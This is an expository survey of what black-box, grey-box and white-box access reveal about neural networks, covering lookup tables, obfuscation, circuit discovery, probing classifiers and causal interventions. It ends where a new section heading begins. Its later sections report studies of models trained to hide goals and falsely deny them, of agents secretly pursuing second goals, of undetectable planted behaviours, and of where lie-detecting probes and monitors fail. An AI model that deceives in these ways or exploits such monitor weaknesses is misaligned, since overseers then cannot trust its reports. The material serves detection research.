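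In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block applied this idea to conversation. He imagined programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, and storing the list in a machine. When somebody types a sentence, the machine picks a random conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

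Block estimated that the list might need $10^{1{,}500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible for his argument to work, since he was attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. On either view, two systems can give the same answers by different procedures.

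For real networks, size is useful evidence against a lookup table. A plain table of answers to every five-token prompt would need $3\times10^{26}$ entries, but gpt-oss-20b has only 20.9 billion weights, so it must produce most of its answers by some more general procedure. This inference requires knowing the number of weights but not their values.

Another of Block's examples shows why the procedure can matter even to someone who cares only about behaviour. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and holds his own by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. If one grandmaster left, Jones would have no moves to copy, and nobody could predict this from a record of his moves in one game.

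### Programs whose code reveals more than their answers

Anyone who holds a program's code can run it as often as they like, which is an advantage over someone who must pay for each query. Cryptographers have asked whether the code could be scrambled so that it gives its holder no other advantage. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first published in 2001) that no method can do this for every program.

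They define an obfuscator $O$ as a procedure that turns a program $P$ into a new program $O(P)$. The new program must compute the same function and must not be vastly longer or slower. It must also be a "virtual black box": if an efficient procedure $A$ can work out some yes/no fact by reading $O(P)$, then another efficient procedure $S$ must do almost as well with queries alone. In symbols,

$$\big|\Pr[A(O(P))=1]-\Pr[S^{P}=1]\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

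where $S^P$ means that $S$ can only query $P$, and $\varepsilon$ is negligible for long programs.

The proof uses two programs that share two secret strings, $a$ and $b$, each $k$ bits long. The first returns one secret if it receives the other, and the second tests whether a program it receives behaves like the first:

$$C(x)=\begin{cases}b & \text{if } x=a\\ 0\ldots0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad D(P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(a)=b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

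An outsider who can only query these programs will almost certainly see nothing but zeros. If the secrets are 128 bits long, a trillion queries to $C$ have about three chances in $10^{27}$ of including $a$. Queries to $D$ don't help either, because the outsider would have to submit a program that returns $b$ when given $a$, and knows neither value. The outsider therefore can't distinguish $C$ from a dummy program that always returns zeros.

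Someone who holds the code can do so in one step, by giving the code of $C$ to $D$ as its input. $D$ runs that code on $a$, gets $b$ and returns 1. Given the dummy program's code instead, $D$ returns 0, except in the very unlikely case that $b$ is all zeros. Scrambling can't prevent this, because the scrambled programs must still compute the same functions. The code-holder doesn't have to understand either program or learn what $a$ and $b$ are.

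Barak and colleagues then combine the two into one program, with an extra input bit that selects $C$ or $D$. This is enough for programs that accept inputs of any length. If $D$ accepts only inputs of a fixed length, the scrambled code of $C$ may be too long for it. They therefore have $D$ supply $a$ in encrypted form and carry out single logical operations on encrypted bits. The code-holder can then work through $C$ one operation at a time without seeing the secret. This version assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

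The strongest form of the result describes a family of programs for which anyone with equivalent code, however scrambled, can efficiently reconstruct the original source code. With queries alone, no efficient procedure can guess one particular bit of information about that source noticeably better than chance.

The theorem shows that access to code sometimes adds information that no feasible number of queries can provide. It doesn't show that this is common, and Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived". But given assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, the example works even for simple programs built from a fixed number of layers of threshold units. These units compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a cutoff, much like simple artificial neurons.

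### When queries recover the weights

Barak and colleagues point out that having the code gives no advantage for any function that queries can identify exactly. Someone with only query access can then write an equivalent program and study that instead. Queries can identify some small neural networks exactly.

Consider a network with one numerical input and two hidden units of a common type called ReLU, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Suppose it computes

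$$f(x)=2\max(0,x-1)+3\max(0,x-4).$$

An outsider who plots the answers will see a flat line up to $x=1$, then a slope of 2 up to $x=4$, and a slope of 5 after that. Each bend marks the point where a unit switches on, and the change in slope gives its strength. The flat stretch on the left shows that neither unit is active there. If the outsider knows that the network has two ReLU units, the plot determines the whole formula.

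The remaining ambiguities don't affect behaviour. Swapping the two units leaves the output unchanged, as does doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight, since $2\max(0,x-1)=\max(0,2x-2)$. Mathematicians call such changes symmetries, and say that the queries recover the weights "up to symmetry". With more inputs, each unit bends the function along a flat boundary instead of at a point, and comparing the gradients on either side gives the unit's incoming weights up to scale.

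This doesn't contradict Block's point that behaviour doesn't determine the internals, because the outsider assumed a particular architecture, which excluded lookup tables. The method also needs precise numerical outputs, which a chat product that returns only text doesn't provide. In deeper networks, the boundaries of later units change direction wherever an earlier unit switches, so the outsider has to work through the layers in turn. Carlini and colleagues' attack on OpenAI's commercial models recovered only the final table of weights.

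### How much a white-box reading can improve prediction

Most white-box tools give partial information about a network, such as a score for how strongly each input influenced the output. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much such information can help someone predict a model's yes/no answers.

Let $D$ be the transcript of queries and answers so far, $V$ an explanation that the investigator has elicited from the model, and $W$ the output of the white-box tool. The investigator has to predict the model's answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information, then

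$$0\le\text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^\star(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ is conditional mutual information. It measures how much $W$ reduces, on average, uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the transcript, the explanation and the new input. Its unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The lower limit is zero because a predictor can always ignore $W$. For the upper limit, let $\eta$ be the probability of "yes" before the investigator sees $W$, and $\eta'$ the probability afterwards. The best predictor picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy is one half plus the average distance of the probability from one half. Seeing $W$ increases that distance by at most $|\eta'-\eta|$. By Pinsker's inequality, $|\eta'-\eta|$ is at most the square root of half the information gained, and averaging over all cases gives the formula.

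If $W$ carries 0.005 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most $\sqrt{0.0025}=0.05$, or 5 percentage points. A reading can achieve this gain. If the investigator starts with even odds and the tool always shifts them to 55–45 in one direction or the other, it provides almost exactly 0.005 nats and raises accuracy from 50 to 55 per cent. But information doesn't always improve accuracy. If "yes" already has a probability of 90 per cent, and the tool moves it to 85 or 95 per cent equally often, "yes" is still the best guess every time, so the tool provides about 0.014 nats without improving accuracy.

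Because of the square root, doubling the possible gain takes four times the information, so a 10-point gain requires at least 0.02 nats. The information also has to be new. If the model has already explained its rule accurately, a tool that finds the same rule inside the network adds nothing. An evaluation that never asked the model for an explanation could wrongly credit the tool with the improvement.

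The bound applies to every model, unlike results about specially constructed programs, but using it requires an estimate of $I$ for the model and tool in question. It also assumes ideal predictors with unlimited computing power. A real investigator might miss a pattern in the transcript until a white-box tool revealed it, and so could gain more than the bound allows an ideal one. The bound is of little use for full access. If $W$ is the complete set of weights and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, then $W$ and $X$ together determine $Y$, and the investigator can find $Y by running the model.

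### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Researchers can answer only one question each time they run a model, but an explanation should cover many. They often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that produces a given behaviour by itself. Even a network with only 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ subsets of neurons, about $10^{30}$, which is too many to try.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether cleverer methods could avoid this search in multi-layer perceptrons. They proved, for example, that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but no method can find one quickly in every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists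 think is false.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), outlines a proof that a fast method for finding circuits would also be a fast method for finding a group of $k$ people in a social network who are all friends with each other. That problem is known to be hard. For any social network, the proof constructs a four-layer neural network with one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and two more. The weights are chosen so that the neural network contains a circuit of $k(k-1)/2+k+2$ neurons exactly when the social network contains a group of $k$ mutual friends. For three friends, the circuit has eight neurons.

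Requiring the circuit to match the network on all possible inputs makes the problem harder, because even checking a proposed circuit may mean considering every input. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that the problem remains hard for shallow networks, and that no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

Adolfi and colleagues did find an easier problem that is still useful. A "quasi-minimal" circuit reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. To find one for a single input, an investigator can remove neurons in a fixed order. The full network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron must change the output. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, but it may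 contain many neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods, which delete one component at a time, succeed mainly at finding circuits of this kind. That would help explain why different methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour.

Even a perfect search may not give a unique explanation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The first component passes on $x_2$, the second and third each pass on $x_1$, the fourth and fifth each compute $x_1\oplus x_2$ (XOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ), and the sixth always gives 0. The network combines all six results with XOR. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output is always $x_2$.

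The first component alone gives the right output, which suggests that the network copies $x_2$. The second and fourth together also give it, since $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$, though neither does alone. This second circuit suggests that the network mixes the inputs and then cancels one out. Both circuits match the full network on every input and contain no unnecessary components. Choosing the smaller one is reasonable if the aim is a short description, but its size is not evidence that the network relies on it more.

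### Worst cases and trained networks

The hardness proofs show that no fast method works for every network, but the networks produced by ordinary training may not be among the difficult ones. Engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues note that the single-input version of circuit finding can be translated into one of these, satisfiability, for which good software exists. They accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far points the other way, because existing methods often find circuits that fail on new data or contain unnecessary parts. This evidence is weaker than the proofs, since the methods themselves could be poor.

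The obfuscation theorem has a similar limitation, because there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would give a network a 128-bit secret and a test for programs that encode it. Someone who wanted to hide something might have a reason to do so. Christiano and colleagues cite a proof that, under cryptographic assumptions, a person can plant a behaviour in a model that no efficient inspection of its weights will detect.

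Researchers can also prove guarantees about particular trained networks. Hadad and colleagues place a copy of a proposed circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. A verifier, a program that proves statements about neural networks, then checks that the two outputs differ by at most a set tolerance $\delta$ for every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of the chosen examples. This covers infinitely many inputs, which sampling cannot do. On standard image-recognition networks, their method found circuits with such guarantees, while tiny changes to the image could make circuits found by sampling disagree with the full network.

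These guarantees apply only near the chosen images, and the networks, which researchers commonly use to test verifiers, were much smaller than current language models. Barez and colleagues point out another difficulty with language models. Most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token, but a behaviour such as misleading a user may develop over hundreds.

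## Reading information out of internal states

White-box access also lets researchers study what information someone could recover from a particular internal state, which is easier than finding the circuit behind a behaviour, a hard task. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a network's activations.

### Training a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the original network as $f$, its activations at layer $\ell$ as $f_\ell(x)$, and the probe as a second function $g$ that maps $f_\ell(x)$ to a property $z$. Suppose $z$ is whether the country in "The capital of France is" lies in Europe. A researcher writes the same prompt for many countries and labels each one European or not. She runs the network on every prompt without changing its weights, and saves the vector above "is" after layer 12. She then fits a logistic regression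 to most of the saved vectors,

$$p(\text{European}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

and measures its accuracy on the countries she left out. The training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, which come to 2,881 numbers for a vector from gpt-oss-20b. The world has only about 200 countries, so a probe of this size could fit almost any labelling of them, even a random one. Only the accuracy on the left-out countries is informative.

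A smaller example shows the arithmetic. Suppose each vector had two numbers, and the researcher trained on four countries and tested on another four.

| Country | Vector $h$ | $h_1-h_2$ | Probability of "European" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (training) | (4, 2) | 2 | 88% |
| Poland (training) | (6, 5) | 1 | 73% |
| Japan (training) | (5, 6) | −1 | 27% |
| Peru (training) | (2, 4) | −2 | 12% |
| Norway (test) | (7, 4) | 3 | 95% |
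| Greece (test) | (3, 1) | 2 | 88% |
| Kenya (test) | (4, 5) | −1 | 27% |
| Chile (test) | (5, 4) | 1 | 73% |

Neither number alone separates the training countries. Logistic regression, with a moderate penalty on large weights, finds $w=(1,-1)$ and $b=0$, so it subtracts the second number from the first. It classifies three of the four test countries correctly but places Chile in Europe. If somebody rotated the whole residual stream, a new probe would find the rotated direction and do equally well. Probes can therefore work even though the individual numbers in the stream have no meaning by themselves.

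### The input already contains the information

Information theory makes it puzzling that a probe could tell us anything new. Let $Z$ be the fact about the country, $X$ the prompt and $H$ the activation. The network computes $H$ from $X$, so the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(Z;H)\le I(Z;X).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The word "France" already determines the continent, and processing the word can't add information about it. Every black-box investigator chooses the prompt, and so has at least as much information about the country as any vector inside the network. Belinkov also cites experiments in which probes recovered a good deal of information from untrained networks with random weights.

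What a probe measures is how easily a reader can extract the information. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare this with intercepting encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, but are useless to somebody who can't decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set of permitted readers $\mathcal V$:

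$$\text{usable information}=U_{\text{before}}-U_{\text{after}}.$$

$U_{\text{before}}$ is the lowest average uncertainty that any function in $\mathcal V$ can reach about the fact without the activation as input, and $U_{\text{after}}$ is the lowest with it. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this usable information equals the mutual information. For a linear probe, $\mathcal V$ contains only linear classifiers.

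Suppose European countries had the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), other countries had (0, 1) and (1, 0), and all four were equally common. The vector determines whether a country is European, so the mutual information is one bit. But no straight line separates the two groups, and a logistic regression can do no better than predict a 50 per cent probability for every country, so a linear reader gets no usable information. If a later layer computes whether the two numbers are equal and adds the result to the stream, the linear reader gains the whole bit. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, this gain doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

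*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a stricter test, which credits a network with learning a property only if an equally simple probe can't find that property in the raw input. The paper notes that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of properties such as gender and the capitals of countries. A linear probe that finds geography in a network given such counts therefore shows little about the network.

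The inequality limits only what activations can reveal about the input, but whether a model has a hidden goal is a fact about its weights. Two models could receive the same text and give the same answer while having different internal states, and those states could hold information that is not in the conversation.

### What the probe learns by itself

A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. For instance, a probe for parts of speech may simply memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this effect with random labels. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict the tags. The network can't have represented these tags, so the probe must have learned them during its own training if it predicts them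 well. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scored 97 per cent on real tags and 92 per cent on random ones would have a selectivity of only five points.

In predicting parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective, which is one reason to prefer them. Belinkov notes that random tags work for properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply the idea to whole sentences. Researchers have to consider what else their probe could be detecting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of thought into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The control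 shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The probes are compared by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All 50 probes in the main comparison had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

### How much survives in the logits

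A network's residual stream may contain far more information than its answer, and grey-box access gives an amount in between. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about an image survives at each stage. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, which all accept images as well as text. Their main dataset was 2,400 computer-drawn scenes, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in various colours. For each scene they asked questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" and told the model to reply in one word. They also made noisy copies of the images, because heavy noise made the models switch from "Yes" to "No".

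A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained linear probes on three richer sources, all recorded as the model produced its first word: the hidden state at the best layer, a trajectory from the tuned lens (which translates each layer's state into provisional token scores), and sets of final logits of varying size.

The questions always named the object's shape, sometimes named its colour, material or size, and never asked about its position or the other objects. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-11B. The first four columns of results show balanced accuracy, and the last shows the average error in estimating the number of background objects.

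| What the probe reads | Shape (always named) | Colour (sometimes named) | Size (sometimes named) | Position (never asked) | Error in background count (never asked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 33% | 12% | 50% | 11% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 100% | 78% | 83% | 28% | 0.73 |
| Trajectories of two tokens | 100% | 66% | 73% | 20% | 1.32 |
| 2 logits | 37% | 14% | 55% | 11% | 1.78 |
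| About 80 logits | 98% | 75% | 72% | 22% | 1.18 |
| About 600 logits | 100% | 78% | 81% | 26% | 0.88 |
| About 600 logits, with only the top 20 visible | 62% | 36% | 66% | 15% | 1.59 |

The probes recovered almost nothing about the objects from two logits, in practice those for "Yes" and "No". From about 80 logits, they recovered about as much as from the trajectories of two tokens, or more. Those trajectories contain about as many numbers as the 80 logits but require white-box access. With 600 logits, the probes did almost as well as with the best hidden state. They recovered colour, material and size more accurately when the question named them, but did much better than chance even when it didn't.

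Results were similar for the other two models and for a set of ordinary photographs. When the question was about something else, probes on the hidden states were 93 to 94 per cent accurate at detecting whether a photograph contained a person. Probes on a few hundred logits were 90 to 92 per cent accurate, and probes on two logits were at chance.

Some of the paper's summaries overstate its results. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that two logits predict the noise with high accuracy, but in the drawn scenes those logits identified the type of noise only 37 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They also say the residual stream retains everything about the scene, but the best hidden states located the object correctly in only 28 to 37 per cent of cases. The probes might have missed information that a nonlinear probe could find.

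Logits and hidden states overlap because each logit is a linear measurement of the final vector. With enough independent measurements, a linear probe on the logits can do almost anything that a linear probe on the final vector can. Some results obtained from activations therefore need only grey-box access, if the interface returns enough logits.

Most commercial interfaces give too few scores. Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated a typical one by showing the probe only the 20 highest scores for each answer and setting all others to the lowest visible value. For Llama, accuracy on colour fell from 78 to 36 per cent, which is still three times the chance rate. An outsider would also need labelled examples. In two tests, 100 queries were enough to beat chance, and accuracy began to level off at around 5,000.

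### Correct answers that a model doesn't give

Researchers can also use probes to look for knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it never appeared. They then paired each correct answer with each incorrect answer to the same question, and scored knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher.

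The ranking could come from token probabilities or from inside the model. One external score was the probability of generating the answer. Another, P(True), was the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and answer. For "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

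| Answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model answered "BMW" about three-quarters of the time, while the probe ranked both correct answers at the top.

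Across the three models, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best external method, with a gap of 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In about 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have risen to 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had been added to the candidates where it was missing.

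The comparison somewhat favours the probe. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the external scores had no such training. They define hidden knowledge as an internal score outperforming every possible external score, but they tested only three external scores. A probe on several hundred logits would have been a fairer comparison, and Fedzechkina and colleagues' results suggest that it might have closed part of the gap. The experiment does show that even a thousand samples of a model's answers can miss a correct answer that a simple probe of its internal states would identify. However, a probe score cannot show whether the model itself ever uses that information.

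### Lie detectors that read text or activations

Researchers have compared probes with text-only readers most directly on lies, usually defined as statements that a model makes but believes to be false. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025) compares a monitor that reads only a conversation with one that also receives a probe's score for each token in it, and finds that the second performs slightly better.

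Text-only methods also did well in Aletheia's Quest, a contest in July 2026 in which 19 teams tried to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, the organisers' basic text judge scored a mean AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.565 to 0.644 for their three probes. EleutherAI's own text-only method reached 0.926. It used a small model to answer the question independently, break the suspect's reply into factual claims and judge whether any was false. Adding white-box signals raised the score to 0.945. One of these signals, the probability that the suspect would answer "no" when asked whether its reply had been honest, needs only grey-box access. EleutherAI used a linear probe only for conversations that involved tools and contained no checkable claims, so activations probably account for only part of this small gain.

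Most of the lies were about checkable facts, which helps a text judge that has learned those facts. A judge can also use what it has learned to guess what the suspect has learned, because models train on much the same text and tend to learn the same things. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every one with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judges distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the small judge could answer the question itself was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

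A judge that reads only the text can't detect a lie when the truth depends on a particular model's training. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that deny having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. Their denials have the same form, so the text doesn't show which model is lying. A probe on the activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, so the activations provide information that the conversation lacks.

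However, Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a simple grey-box method, asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the logits for "Yes" and "No". Across eight models with hidden goals, this method recovered information from the logits that was absent from the text, with a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes also performed well as monitors of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood, and designed the larger ones to take input from several layers and many tokens at once. On two collections of tasks in which some agents secretly pursued a second goal, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The strongest text monitors, which were given the agents' actions but not their reasoning, reached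 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger when false alarms were limited to 1 per cent of innocent steps. Under that limit, the best probe for one large model detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text monitor. Probes also need far less computation than a second large model.

### Probes on unfamiliar lies

Probes often do much worse on lies unlike those in their training data. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's sex, and to deny it when asked. They then compared how well detectors caught these lies and lies that models were prompted to tell.

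| Detector | Access | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | White-box | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | White-box | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Scores for answers to unrelated questions | Grey-box | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A text judge that also read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That score overstates the judge's ability, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The judge also needs access to reasoning that many products hide. The probes failed partly because their thresholds were badly placed. Both had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, so they ranked them much better than their balanced accuracy suggests. Threshold errors can also inflate results. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how an earlier study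 had set its threshold, the share of lies caught fell from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

More varied training data seems to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own, and got AUROCs above 0.90 on five of the eight. The earlier probes therefore scored lower partly because of how they were trained. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that a single general probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure relies on hindsight, because people monitoring a model don't know in advance which type of deception to expect.

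A probe may even score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Each of the five linear probes that EleutherAI ran on a wide range of datasets did this on at least one of them. This can happen when a probe has learned to detect something that merely accompanied lying in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes three tests for this problem, in which true answers have a feature that usually goes with lies. In one, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe is tested on a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will label the correct answer a lie. The other tests used true answers that were unlikely in context, or that contradicted the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Each of the eight existing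 probes failed at least one test. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three.

Role-play also makes it unclear what a probe should count as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues had models play characters such as a flat-earther, and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Many probes failed to flag such statements. That is an error under this definition, but a probe that tracked the character's beliefs would also fail to flag them. Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar case in a model they had trained to promote a fictional company to business customers but not to users of the free version. Their probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2 per cent of the same denials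 to free users. They interpret the lower figure as the model not believing, in its role with free users, that it had the goal. An auditor who tested only the free version would probably have found neither the promotion nor an internal sign of it.

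## Why a reading should follow the system's own encoding

A probe can recover information from a network's activations without showing that the network uses it. Information is decodable from a state if some outside reader can recover it. The network uses the information if changing it in that state would change the network's output. A short argument explains why the difference matters:

1. A vector of numbers stands for something only under a code, meaning a rule for reading it.
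2. An outsider can read the vector with a code that no part of the network follows.
3. The vector affects the network's behaviour only through the later parts that read it.
4. An explanation of the behaviour must therefore read the vector as those later parts do.

Activations match countless facts about the input, much as a tree's rings match its age whether or not anyone counts them. From the vector above "is" in "The capital of France is", someone might recover the continent, the length of the country's name or the colours of its flag. One could call these correlations information even if nothing reads them, but they don't show which facts, if any, helped to produce "Paris". Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this with throwing block letters into a pond. Somebody with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples,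 but that wouldn't show that the pond represents it.

A state's effects don't determine its meaning by themselves. If a high value in some unit makes the output "Paris" more likely, the unit might stand for France or for French cities in general, and only the inputs that raise it can show which. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites a line of philosophers who tie a state's content to both its causes and its effects. Probes usually test only how a state relates to the input.

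### Decoders that supply the content

The more a decoder can compute on its own, the less its success shows about the network. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, points out that you could claim to find all the prime numbers in a string of zeros by picking out the second, third, fifth and seventh zeros and so on. The primes would come from the rule for picking zeros. He also says that he can't recognise German verbs, but that a mind-reader could tell when he was looking at one by using their own knowledge of German to combine his brain's responses to the letters.

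In the same way, a probe as large as GPT-4 could probably find a pattern for "beliefs about other people's beliefs" in a toy language model that fails every question on the subject. The toy model's activations still contain much of the text, and the probe can work out the beliefs from that text itself.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in verbalisers, language models that receive another model's activations and describe them in words. They began with questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two verbalisers averaged 64 per cent. The same model averaged 64 per cent when it received only the original text, so these questions couldn't show that the activations added anything.

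Li and colleagues then invented people and gave each a country, a favourite food and other attributes. They taught these facts to the verbalisers but not to the target, the model whose activations the verbalisers were describing. A faithful description couldn't include facts that the target had never learned, but the verbalisers got 12 to 50 per cent of them right, depending on the method and the attribute. Guessing probably explains some of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and one method got an attempt for every layer. However, the two methods averaged 27 and 37 per cent with this target, and 24 and 35 per cent with a target that had learned the facts. If the verbalisers had been reading the facts from the target, they should have scored higher with the one that had learned them.

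### Perfect probes that explain nothing

Simple probes can supply less content of their own, but even the simplest probe can read a state that the network ignores. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, show this with a network that adds three whole numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. It has three hidden units and one output:

$$u_1=i+j,\qquad u_2=i+j+k,\qquad u_3=k,\qquad y=0\,u_1+1\,u_2+0\,u_3.$$

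For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. The network multiplies the first and third hidden values by zero, so only the 9 in the second unit reaches the output. A researcher might instead guess that the network adds the first two inputs, stores the third and then combines them. Probes would seem to confirm this guess, because the first unit always equals the sum of the first two inputs and the third unit always equals the third input. A probe that just copies either value never makes a mistake.

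Suppose a different network has the same hidden units but output weights of 1, 0 and 1. For the same inputs, it computes 5 + 4 = 9. Its hidden values and outputs match the original network's on every input, so neither behavioural tests nor probes could distinguish the two. But the researcher's guess is right only about the second network.

Changing the hidden values does distinguish the networks. The table shows the result of running each network on 2, 3 and 4 with one hidden value replaced by the value it takes for the inputs 4, 5 and 6.

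| Hidden value replaced | Output with weights 0, 1, 0 | Output with weights 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| First unit, 5 becomes 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Second unit, 9 becomes 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Third unit, 4 becomes 6 | 9 | 11 |

Geiger and colleagues call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. Someone who could read the output weights would reach the same conclusion without running the network. In a network with many layers, tracing the effect of a state through the weights is much harder, so researchers usually intervene instead.

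### Information that trained networks store and ignore

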